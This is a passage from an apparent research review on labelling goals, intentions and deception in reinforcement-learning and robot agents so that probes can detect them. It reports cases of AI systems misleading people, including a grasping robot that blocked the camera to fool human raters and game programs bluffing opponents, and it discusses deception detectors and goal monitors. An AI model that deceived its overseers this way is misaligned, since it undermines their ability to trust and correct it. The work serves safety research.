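E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

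Here π is the agent's policy, π′ is an alternative, U is the agent's utility (how good the result is for it), and E is an average over chance events. Y is the set of effects that someone guarantees. It must be the smallest set that makes the inequality true, which excludes effects that contribute nothing.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose Bob values the payment at 10 and the garage at 4, and doesn't care about the car. The fire is then worth 6 to him.

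| Guaranteed without a fire | Value to Bob of not lighting it | Did he intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | |
| The insurance payment | 10 | Yes, since 10 is at least 6 |
| The destruction of Alice's car | 0 | No, since 0 is less than 6 |
| Both | 10 | Only the payment, which is enough by itself |

Bob may have known that the car would burn. The definition still counts its destruction as a side effect, because it gave him no reason to light the fire. Necessary means do count as intended. If a robot has to stop people from switching it off in order to fetch coffee, it intends to stop them. (The formal definition of deception builds on intention.)

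Checking the inequality requires knowing the agent's utility and beliefs, which an observer rarely does. Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which the experimenter guarantees the effect and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such change and switches policies only when it gains by doing so. The behavioural test also avoids part of the problem with rewards, because R₁ and R₂ in the doorway example lead to the same behaviour however the environment changes, and so imply the same intentions.

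This suggests a way to label activations. The experimenter saves a state in the simulator, runs the agent from it twice, once normally and once with the effect guaranteed, and labels the state by whether the agent's behaviour changed. Ward and colleagues didn't train probes, but they applied the test to existing results from CoinRun. With the coin directly in front of it, the standard agent carried on to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end, which means it had intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check every combination of effects. Putting the coin in front of the agent also makes the coin easy to get rather than guaranteed. A stricter test would give the agent the coin at the start and let the level continue.

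The test can also find intentions where there probably are none. A thermostat stops heating if another heat source warms the room, so it would count as intending the warmth. An agent might also change its behaviour because the edited scene confuses it. Ward and colleagues found a related problem with the language model GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

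A second method uses only records of ordinary behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, sort an agent's states into a limited number of types and count how often each action and transition occurs. Someone then proposes a desire d, which consists of a set of states and an action to take in them, such as putting an onion in the pot. The intention score is the probability that the agent will fulfil the desire from state s:

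I_d(s) = Σ P(a_d | last state of the path) × P(path)

The sum covers every path from s to a state where the agent could fulfil the desire, and a_d is the action that fulfils it. Suppose an agent holding an onion goes straight to the pot with probability 0.8 and, once there, puts the onion in with probability 0.9. With probability 0.2 it goes to a counter instead, and from there it goes to the pot with probability 0.5. Its score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the agent counts as having the intention.

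Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this on 1,500 observed episodes of the soup-making game Overcooked. In one common type of state, a player stood at a finished pot holding a dish, and its score for delivering soup was 0.505. Their threshold was 0.5, so they labelled the player as intending to deliver. A threshold of 0.51 would have reversed the label. The score was this low because the player often left the delivery to its partner, who might also be picking up a dish. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), a longer account by the same group, recommends checking states with no attributed intention for desires that the observer hasn't thought of.

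The score helps predict what an agent will do, but it doesn't separate an intended effect from a side effect. Bob's fire is as likely to destroy the car as to bring in the payment, so both would get high scores if someone proposed them as desires. With a threshold of 0.5, the CoinRun agent would on average count as intending to get the coin, and so would the baseline that only moves right. The method can also miss intentions, because an agent that tries something difficult and usually fails gets a low score.

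### Whether a correct label exists

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues admit that their attributions may not be strictly correct, but defend them as practical. This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour. On the rival view, a goal is a state inside the system that causes its actions.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goals objectively. One reason they give is that behaviour doesn't determine how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat, and each further test rules out only some of these descriptions. They also argue that different systems can have the same goal in very different internal forms, and that a goal may lie partly outside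 the system. For example, a mouse might reliably find cheese while only representing something yellow.

They support the second argument with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Both linear and nonlinear probes did no better than chance. This is a reason to doubt that one probe will work across separately trained networks. It is much weaker evidence against the probes considered here, which read the activations of a single network as its situation changes. The small networks also only classified data points, so it is doubtful that they had goals.

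Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue for examining an agent's internal representations because behaviour alone can't distinguish an agent that lacks a goal from one that lacks the ability to reach it. An agent with a bad goal may also behave well while doing so serves that goal. They studied a language model moving through a grid towards a marked square. Their probes recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the moves ahead, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with both. Yet when the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. A map that shows the key and the target doesn't explain why the model was drawn to the key. Similarly, the cheese channels in the maze network don't explain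 why the network was drawn to the cheese.

If goals are descriptions by an observer, a label is correct to the extent that it predicts behaviour over a stated range of situations. Two labels that predict equally well are then equally correct, and there is no further fact for a probe to detect. Langosco and colleagues show how to measure this precisely in a small grid world, by comparing how probable a path was if the agent was heading for one of the squares with how probable it was under a fixed policy without a goal. The path of a misgeneralising agent was millions of times more probable if the agent was heading for a square. But the result depends on the list of possible goals, and they concede that a useful list is hard to write for a complex environment.

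If goals are internal states, a label can be correct even if behaviour has never revealed it, and a probe could be right where a hindsight label is wrong. Something like this happened with plans in Leela, whose network represented winning lines that it didn't play. The experimenter would still need some correctly labelled examples to train the probe, and interventions to check that the state it reads guides behaviour in new situations. There may also be no such state. The CoinRun agent's actions favoured going right while its critic favoured the wall, so an experimenter who wants a single label for its goal would first have to decide which part the label should describe.

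## Agents and tests in which the goal is known

An experimenter who can't infer an agent's goal from its behaviour may be able to choose the goal in advance. The simplest way is to give the agent its goal as an input, such as a written instruction to a robot, and use that input as the label. Another way is to train several agents that differ only in their rewards, say one for red keys and one for blue, and label each agent's activations with its reward. An experimenter with only one agent, already trained, can list the goals it might have and build a test in which each goal requires a different action. Moving the coin in CoinRun was such a test.

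The labels can still be wrong, because an agent may ignore its instruction or learn a goal other than its reward, and a test can only distinguish between the goals on the list. Arghal and colleagues note that tests in designed environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent is a perfect maximiser, generalises perfectly to each new environment and is fully observable. They doubt that agents built on language models meet these conditions, and there is little reason to think a small maze agent meets them any better.

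### A robot that did the forbidden task

Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, gave OpenVLA the goal as an input. Ten tasks, such as putting the bowl on the stove, share one simulated scene, so only the instruction specifies which task the robot should do. A program checked all ten goal conditions at every step. The executed goal is the first condition that held for five steps in a row or until the rollout ended. If none did, the rollout counts as a stall.

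The experimenters used plain instructions, prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove", and redirects, in which the instruction changed partway through.

| Instruction | Rollouts | Robot did the task last named | Robot did another task | Robot stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 352 | 273 | 0 | 79 |
| Negated | 120 | 95 | 0 | 25 |
| Redirected | 285 | 99 | 23 | 163 |

The robot did the forbidden task in 79 per cent of the negated rollouts, about as often as it did a task it was told to do. The ten instructions used to fine-tune this version of OpenVLA contained no negations, which may explain why. Although "not" had no detectable effect on which task the robot did, a linear probe could tell it from neutral words of the same length, with balanced accuracy of 100 per cent at layer 4 of the network and 76 per cent at layer 28.

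Srivastava and Aqlan trained their goal probe on the plain rollouts, labelling every step with the goal executed in that rollout. They then showed OpenVLA scenes from a task X with different instructions. Up to layer 28, the probe gave X a probability of at least 0.73 whether the instruction was "X", "not X" or "please X". When the instruction named another task, the probability fell to 0.05 or less.

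They conclude that the probe reflects the goal named in the instruction. The negated rollouts can't establish this, because the robot usually went on to do X, so a probe that reads the instruction and a probe that reads the robot's actual goal would both output "X". The training labels don't separate the two either, because in the plain rollouts the robot either did the instructed task or stalled, and never did a different task.

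The redirects are more informative, since the robot often failed to switch. To detect this, Srivastava and Aqlan compared the goals that the new instruction rules out with those it allows:

score = max log p(ruled-out goal) − max log p(allowed goal)

Here p is the probability the probe gives each goal. Suppose the new instruction is to put the bowl on the plate, and the probe gives the stove 0.6 and the plate 0.2. The score is ln 0.6 − ln 0.2, or about 1.1, which suggests that the robot is still heading for the stove. A probe that read only the instruction would favour the plate regardless of what the robot did, so its score couldn't show whether the robot complied.

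Some pairs of tasks were much easier to switch between than others. The robot followed all 24 redirects for one pair and none of 24 for another. A predictor that knew only the pair and the time of the change had an AUROC of 0.96 over all redirects, which is higher than the goal probe's 0.94. The fairer comparison is therefore between rollouts of the same pair, 60 steps after the change:

| What the monitor uses | Within-pair AUROC |
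|---|---|
| Goal probe, layer 32 (the last) | 0.88 |
| Image features and the words of the instruction | 0.87 |
| True positions of the arm and objects | 0.79 |
| Task pair and time of the change | 0.76 |
| Goal probe, layer 4 | 0.67 |

The layer-32 probe evidently uses more information than the instruction. But the probe on images and text does almost as well, though it uses a separate vision network and has no access to OpenVLA's activations. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.06. The scores are close possibly because, after 60 steps, the camera images show which way the arm is moving. OpenVLA may well represent its goal, but the layer-32 probe's score is not evidence that it does, since a probe without OpenVLA's activations can match it. A better test would compare the two probes in the first few steps after a redirect, before the arm has moved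 far.

Interventions are stronger evidence. Srivastava and Aqlan kept the image the same, replaced activations from one instruction with those from another, and measured how far the first part of the robot's movement changed to match the second instruction, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). At layer 8, replacing the activations at the words of the instruction gave 0.94, and replacing those at the last token of the prompt gave 0.04. From layer 16 onwards, the figures were 0.18 and 0.77. The information that selects the task therefore moves from the instruction to the last token between layers 12 and 16.

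The goal probe reads activations at the last token, but edits there didn't redirect the robot. Adding a fixed vector at the instruction words in layer 8 made it do the other task in 12 of 18 rollouts. In layers 12 to 20, fixed vectors and one-off replacements failed in all 158 rollouts, including 68 that used the difference between the average activations for the two goals. OpenVLA produces each movement as a series of tokens, and the later ones can still use the unedited instruction. Replacing the activations at every one of these tokens in layer 24 redirected the robot in 15 of 18 rollouts. An experimenter who tested edits only at the last token would have wrongly concluded that the robot didn't use the goal the probe found there.

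### Goals in the weights of a Craftax agent

The blog post *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* looks for goals in an agent that receives no instruction. The agent is a transformer with 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It earns rewards for many achievements, some of which depend on others. For example, it needs wood to make a crafting table and a table to make a pickaxe.

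The author trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the best next step obvious. Adding the probes' weights to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

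The post concludes that the agent doesn't represent these goals explicitly. The equal scores are weak evidence for this, since a network can store something that is also visible on the screen. The failed interventions are better evidence, but these probes, like the birth-year probes, may have found directions that the network doesn't use.

The author then tried changing weights instead of activations. They fine-tuned copies of the agent on single rewards, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, with a penalty for large changes to the weights. They transplanted only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, was enough to make the original agent do as well as the fine-tuned copy.

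Fine-tuning on the same reward with different random seeds changed many of the same weights. Fine-tuning the agent to hunt zombies and fine-tuning it to hunt skeletons also changed overlapping sets of weights, as expected for tasks that need similar skills. When the author transplanted the weights for two rewards together, the agent usually pursued both. The author interprets this to mean that the agent has separate reflexes for each goal, which fine-tuning strengthens or weakens, and no general planner that could take any goal.

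These copies could provide unusually clean labels. An experimenter could run the original agent and a torch-making copy on the same observation and label the activations by which network produced them, so the probe could not rely on differences on the screen. The probe might still distinguish the copy by a side effect of fine-tuning unrelated to torches. To check for this, the experimenter could train the probe on copies from some random seeds and test it on copies from other seeds, with copies fine-tuned on other rewards as controls.

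### Ordered keys and planted rewards

In Heist, a maze game, an agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. The blog post *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* uses the stage of the game as the label. If the blue key is gone and the green one isn't, the target is the green key. Linear probes identified the current target with 20.0 per cent accuracy in the first layer, 99.3 per cent in the third and 20.4 per cent in the last.

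However, the remaining keys are visible, and the locks force the agent to take them in order. The third-layer probe may therefore detect which keys are left rather than which one the agent is pursuing. The author separated some of these possibilities using a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a key or the gem in each arm. An agent that pursued only the gem would go straight to it, but this one went to the blue key first in 93 per cent of runs, even though no lock required it to. The other 7 per cent would be a good test of the probe, because in those runs the agent's choice departed from the usual order.

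Adding the same number to every activation in a layer also changed which key the agent chose. An offset of 4.8 in the fourth layer sent it to the green key first in 94 per cent of runs, and an offset of −5.8 sent it to the red key in 52 per cent. The author points out that activations in this network become less negative as the agent collects keys, so a positive offset imitates a later stage of the game. If so, the offset changes how far along the game appears to be, much as editing the cheese channels in the maze network changed where the cheese appeared to be.

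Researchers can also build the goal into a network by hand. In the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) described making toy models that contain a known reward and then testing whether probes find it. This is the only design here that labels the internal state itself. But it was very easy to see how the first of these models planned, and he came to consider them unrealistic. He turned to a trained Sokoban network like the one that Taufeeque and colleagues later studied. A probe that finds a hand-built goal may not find one that training has spread over thousands of weights.

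A less artificial option is to train a network on behaviour whose goals are known, without giving the network those goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a transformer on records of goal-directed movement in a grid world, without marking the subgoals. Linear probes identified the subgoals with about 30 per cent accuracy in the early layers and about 50 per cent from the middle onwards, so the network had inferred some of them. However, these were the goals of whoever produced the records, and a network can infer someone's goal in order to predict their moves without sharing that goal.

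### Goals left over from earlier training

Labelling an agent with its reward assumes that training produced the matching goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents trained on two rewards in turn. Their agents move through small mazes towards an object with a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 on two objects in sequence. They then tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 episodes for each of 276 different pairs.

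The agents had fairly consistent preferences, although their training had never required them to choose between two rewarded objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

P(A rather than B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

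To predict preferences from the training history, they gave every feature, such as "red" or "cross", a value, and let an object's score be the sum of its features' values. In a simplified form that treats all features alike, training on an object changes the values by

w′ = w + ((1 − φ · w) / ‖φ‖²) φ

Here w lists the values, and φ has a 1 for each feature of the object and a 0 for the others. The rule raises the object's score to 1 and divides the increase equally between its colour and its shape. Starting from zero, it gives the following values:

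| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the agent already values red when the second stage begins, so the red cross starts with a score of 0.5 and the cross shape gains little. Between a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would tend to choose the diamond (0.5 against 0.25) even though its latest reward was for a cross, so the label "wants crosses" would be wrong.

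The real agents followed the same pattern. They kept valuing features from the first stage, valued repeated features more, and valued a new feature less when it came with a familiar one. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most, so Brown and Young's full model also lets some features gain value faster than others. The model has 57 parameters, fitted to 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects. It picked the preferred object of a pair in 79 per cent of clear cases, compared with 72 per cent for a version given only the last stage of training. A version given both stages but not their order did almost as well as the full model, so the order made little difference overall.

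Each agent had a single random seed, and all used the same architecture. Still, the results are a good reason to label agents by their measured preferences rather than by their latest reward. The researchers didn't probe activations, but their agents would be well suited to it.

### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists can test whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. The review *Investigating habits* describes an early version of the test by Adams. Rats first learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams next paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats developed an aversion to it. The rats then returned to the lever, which now produced nothing. Moderately trained rats pressed it less than before.

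In a procedure psychologists call outcome devaluation, rats learn that pressing a lever produces a reward, and separately learn to associate the reward with illness. Pressing the lever has never made them ill, so to press less they have to combine the two things they learned. Psychologists call this behaviour goal-directed. An animal that presses merely because it sees the lever would carry on pressing, which they call habitual behaviour.

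The final test has to withhold the reward, because otherwise the animal could learn from receiving it during the test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats whose food had been devalued pressed the lever as much as the other rats when no food was delivered, but pressed less once food returned. Testing only with food would have made habitual rats look goal-directed.

An experimenter can't label an agent's behaviour as habit just because its training was long, since long training doesn't always turn goal-directed actions into habits. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites a series of animal studies in which it did, and reproduces the procedure with a simulated agent, devaluing the food by changing its reward from 1 to −1. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many other studies the actions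 stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an agent plans. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an agent could also pass with a successor representation, a stored table of how much time it can expect to spend in each later state. The value of pressing the lever is then

V(lever) = Σ M(lever, s) R(s)

where M(lever, s) is the stored expectation for state s, and R(s) is the reward there. If M(lever, food) is 0.9 and the reward for food falls from 1 to 0, the value of pressing falls from 0.9 to 0 without any looking ahead. For labelling a goal this may not matter. Either way, the agent keeps the value of the outcome separate from the action, and that value is what a goal probe should find.

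In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) design a version for machines, as part of a proposal for testing theories of compulsive behaviour. The experimenter trains one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for a long time. The experimenter then sets the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, or tells both copies that the outcome is worthless, and tests them without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber warn that an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways, so they would also silence the direct pathway from cue to response, if one can be identified, and check whether sensitivity to the outcome returns.

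### Whether a frozen policy could pass

A deployed policy usually has fixed weights and receives no reward signal. If it also has no memory, its action depends only on the current observation o:

action ~ π(a | o)

The reward doesn't appear in this formula. Setting the reward for food to zero changes neither the observation nor the weights, so the agent will press the lever just as often as before. It fails the test whether it was heading for the food or reacting to the lever, so its failure can't be used as a label. A policy can pass only if it receives information that the outcome has lost its value.

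Memory can provide one. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, recurrent networks with weights fixed for sessions of 500 trials still adjusted their choices from trial to trial, because they received each previous choice and its outcome as input. A network like this could in principle encounter worthless food in one phase and avoid the lever in the next. The test would have to use a combination of situations that the network hadn't met in training, because otherwise the network might only have learned a rule such as "after a bad outcome, do something else".

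An agent that plans with a world model and a separate estimate of reward could pass the devaluation test if someone lowered its estimate for food. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that agents which search ahead with a model can act for reasons, in a reasonable sense of the phrase, and that other systems trained by reinforcement learning are also agents, but in a more minimal sense. The devaluation test divides agents slightly differently, since an agent with a successor representation passes without searching ahead.

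If a robot takes instructions, the experimenter can tell it about the change. The prohibitions given to OpenVLA come close to this, and it carried on despite them in 79 per cent of rollouts. This isn't good evidence of habit, because the robot may not have understood "not". The experimenter would first have to find a prohibition that the robot demonstrably understands.

For a policy without memory or instructions, the closest equivalent of the rat experiment is to unfreeze the weights for a while. The experimenter would place the agent next to the food, far from the lever, train it with a reward of −1 for eating, then freeze the weights again and return it to the lever. This training might weaken lever pressing by damaging the network, so the agent should have two levers that produce different foods, only one of which loses its value. If the agent stops pressing the lever for that food but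 keeps pressing the other, the experimenter can label the earlier activations at the first lever "acting for the food". Ward and colleagues' test of intention makes a similar comparison, but guarantees the outcome instead of making it worthless.

### From assigned goals to unassigned ones

A probe used for safety has to work on agents whose goals nobody chose. There are two reasons to doubt that a probe trained on agents with assigned goals will.

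Separately trained networks don't share a coordinate system. Swapping two activations in a network, along with the weights that feed into them or use them, leaves the network's behavior unchanged, but a probe that weights those activations differently will then give wrong answers. Two networks trained from different starting points can differ by many such swaps and in more complicated ways. Rajcic and Søgaard ran into a version of this problem when they failed to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Reusing a probe is more promising across copies fine-tuned from one original, because most of their weights are still nearly the same.

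The other difficulty is that an agent with one fixed goal may not represent that goal in its activations. A robot that can receive ten instructions needs some activations that differ between them. An agent trained only to find cheese can have its goal built into its weights, so that its activations represent the location of the cheese and the walls but not the fact that it is looking for cheese. The results of transplanting weights in Craftax are consistent with this. A probe that reads the goal of an agent with changeable goals would then have no corresponding variable to read in an agent with a fixed goal.

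The OpenVLA redirects partially test whether probes carry over. The probe was trained on rollouts in which the robot did the instructed task or stalled, and it still worked when the robot departed from a new instruction. But the network was the same, all ten goals had been assigned in training, and the camera was about as informative as before.

Agents like those of Brown and Young would allow a stricter test. An experimenter could fine-tune many copies of one agent on known objects and train a probe to detect whether a copy prefers crosses or diamonds. They would then test the probe on new copies that were last rewarded for crosses but still prefer diamonds from an earlier stage of training. Every copy sees the same image at the first step of a maze, so an observation baseline can't do better than chance. If the probe identified the leftover preference in the new copies, it would have detected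 something that can't be inferred from the image or the latest reward.

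## Labels for deceptive states in agents that make no statements

Brown and Young's agents reveal their leftover preferences as soon as someone tests for them, but other agents act in ways that mislead an observer about what they have, know or want. An experimenter can compare a language model's lie with the facts. An agent that only moves pieces or drives motors makes no statements, so a label for deception has to come from what it does.

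### Misleading conduct without speech

*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) reports a simulation in which groups of ten robots looked for food in an arena that also contained poison. Each robot could shine a blue light that the others could see. It gained a point for every unit of time it spent near the food, where only eight robots could fit. Each robot had 33 genes that determined how its sensors controlled its movement and light. The highest-scoring 20 per cent of robots passed on their genes, with mutations, for 500 generations.

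At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food, more of them gathered around it, so the light was brightest there and attracted competitors. Selection then favoured robots that stayed dark near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near the food, though 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half the time. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by flashing. The pressure to stay dark therefore weakened before the light stopped carrying information about the food.

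Game-playing programs also mislead their opponents. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) describes how AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, sent forces to a place it wasn't going to attack, as a distraction. Pluribus, a poker program, made a large bet without the best cards and scared the other players into folding.

In the board game Stratego, players can't see the rank of an opposing piece until it fights. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows DeepNash, another DeepMind program, chasing an enemy 8 with an unrevealed Scout (rank 2) as though the Scout were the 10. The opponent brought up its Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost it to the Scout. In another position, DeepNash moved its real 10 like a weaker piece, and the opponent lost an 8 attacking it.

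A robot can mislead the people who train it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was trained to grasp objects using human judgements of its behaviour. It learned instead to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue.

These cases differ in what the observer believes afterwards. *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning* separates hiding information from presenting misleading information. Mitri's robots mostly hid the food's location, while DeepNash led its opponent to a false conclusion about the Scout. A probe trained on one kind of behaviour might not detect the other.

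### Three levels of deception

An observer can be wrong because of something an agent did without the agent having aimed at that. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale from research on animals:

- Passive deception doesn't depend on the situation. A stick insect looks like a twig whether or not a bird is watching.
- Conditioned deception is a response to a cue, either innate or learned. An opossum plays dead when threatened. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner believes.
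- Tactical deception happens because of its expected effect on another's beliefs. A poker player bluffs because they expect the opponent to think their hand is strong, and would act differently if they expected the opponent to see through it.

Safety researchers worry mostly about the tactical level, because a system that plans around its overseers' beliefs may also evade their tests. Mitri's robots are probably at the conditioned level. They changed their light in response to what they sensed, and 33 genes are probably too few to encode much of a model of what other robots believe. The grasping robot may also have learned only that a certain gripper position earned approval. For AlphaStar, Pluribus and DeepNash, the behaviour fits both conditioned and tactical deception.

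### A definition based on behaviour

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition from causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events, decisions and payoffs affect one another. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one doesn't hold oneself. In their version, agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

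- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes φ, and φ is false.
- S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. In roughly Ward and colleagues' sense, S intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove S's reason for choosing its policy. An experimenter can therefore check all three conditions by changing what the agents observe or how one of them responds, without questioning them.

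Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees that move before deciding whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

In equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 points by defending, but would get only 1 by retreating, because T would attack. T then falsely believes that S is strong, since it holds back as it would against a strong S and would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. S also intends T to hold back, since a weak S would retreat and get 3 points if T were certain not to attack.

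Even with its third condition, the definition doesn't require the deceiver to know the truth. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't depend on its strength. By the behavioural test, S therefore believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak.

Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program that goes through every possible outcome of the chance events and checks whether S deceives T in any of them, relative to an honest reference policy. They used it during training to reject deceptive policies, and the agent learned the best honest policy instead of the deceptive one it learned without the check. Such a program could also label individual situations, but their games have a single move and a fixed policy for T, and a game as large as Stratego has too many cases to check them all.

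### A one-card bluffing game

A small poker game shows how training a probe on these labels can go wrong. Two players each put one chip in the pot. The bettor draws a card that is strong or weak with equal probability, and the observer has a middling card that beats a weak one and loses to a strong one. The bettor can either bet another chip or check, which means the players compare cards immediately. If the bettor bets, the observer must either match the chip (call) or give up the pot (fold).

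A strong hand always bets, and a weak hand bets one time in three. With these stakes, that is the rate at which the observer does equally well by calling or folding. Before the bet, the observer gives a strong hand a probability of 0.5. Afterwards it is

P(strong | bet) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75

In 12 typical deals, the results are as follows:

| Card | Action | Deals | Observer's probability of "strong" afterwards | Label "bluff" |
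|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Bet | 6 | 0.75 | No |
| Weak | Bet | 2 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Weak | Check | 4 | 0 | No |

The obvious label for deception is "weak hand and bet". An experimenter can compute it without error for millions of deals, but it only combines two facts visible to anyone who can see the card and the table. If one activation is 1 for a weak card and another is 1 for a bet, a linear probe can add them and subtract 1.5. The result is positive only for a bluff, so the probe is always right, even if the network doesn't represent the observer or any intention to mislead.

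An observation baseline reveals the problem only if it includes both the card and the bet. Ranking the deals by the card alone puts each bluff above the six strong hands and level with the four weak hands that checked, so the AUROC is (6 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.8. A probe that reads the network after the bet can score 1.0. The difference comes entirely from knowing the action, so it is not evidence of a hidden intention. A baseline with both the card and the bet would also score 1.0.

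Networks commonly output a probability of betting, here one third for a weak hand, and a random draw then decides the action. Reading such a network before the bet doesn't help, because its activations are identical whether the weak hand goes on to bet or to check, so no probe can beat 0.8. Any intention in such an agent belongs to the policy of sometimes betting weak hands rather than to an individual bluff, so the policy is what needs a label.

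The label also conflicts with the definition that Sahbane and colleagues use. If the observer also plays at equilibrium, it calls two bets in three. When it calls a bluff, it doesn't act as though the hand were strong, so only the bluffs that end in a fold count as deception under that definition. A probe for intention should treat both kinds of bluff alike, because the bettor acts the same way in both until the observer responds.

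### When the observer already knows

A better label comes from asking whether the bettor would still bet if the observer knew the card. The experimenter gives the network the same weak card twice, once face down and once face up, in such a way that the network's input shows that the observer can see it. The label is the change in the probability of a bet:

Δ = P(bet | weak card, hidden) − P(bet | weak card, seen)

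An observer who sees the bettor's weak card will always call, so betting can only lose a chip. A bettor that bluffs because of what the observer believes should therefore stop, giving Δ = 1/3 − 0 = 1/3, while one that simply bets one weak hand in three will carry on, giving Δ = 0. The experimenter can read both probabilities from the network's output without waiting for a bluff.

This comparison needs a control, because a face-up card might change the bettor's behaviour simply by being unusual. The experimenter can turn up an irrelevant card and check that the bettor's behaviour stays the same. The test is also limited for the grasping robot. If the robot's input doesn't show where the camera is, it can't react when someone moves the camera, so it would fail whatever it had learned.

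Passing the test doesn't prove tactical deception either. A network trained with both hidden and visible cards might learn a separate habit for each. Smith and colleagues suggest checking whether the dog stops whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, but a dog could stop because it has learned that whining doesn't work on an owner with folded arms. A stricter test changes what the observer knows in a way that didn't come up in training.

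Stratego offers several ways to test whether an agent bluffs because of its opponent's beliefs. Suppose the agent chases an 8 with an unrevealed Scout. The experimenter can mark the Scout as revealed, which is an ordinary situation in the game. They can also leave the Scout hidden but have the opponent capture the agent's real 10 earlier, so that the opponent can work out that the chasing piece isn't the 10. An agent that bluffs because of the opponent's beliefs should become less willing to chase in both cases. The second test is harder to pass by habit, because the Scout itself hasn't changed.

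An experimenter can also estimate the opponent's belief directly. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information*, built Ataraxos, a Stratego program that beat the most decorated human player with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. Players noticed that it uses some bluffs less than people do, and others that people consider too risky. It includes a belief network trained on games between copies of the program to predict hidden pieces from what a player can see. If an experimenter ran this network from the opponent's side, it would give the probabilities that the opponent should assign to the possible identities of each of Ataraxos's hidden pieces. The experimenter could then check whether Ataraxos bluffs more when the opponent is more likely to be fooled. These estimates would be less reliable against people, who play differently from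 the copies in the training games.

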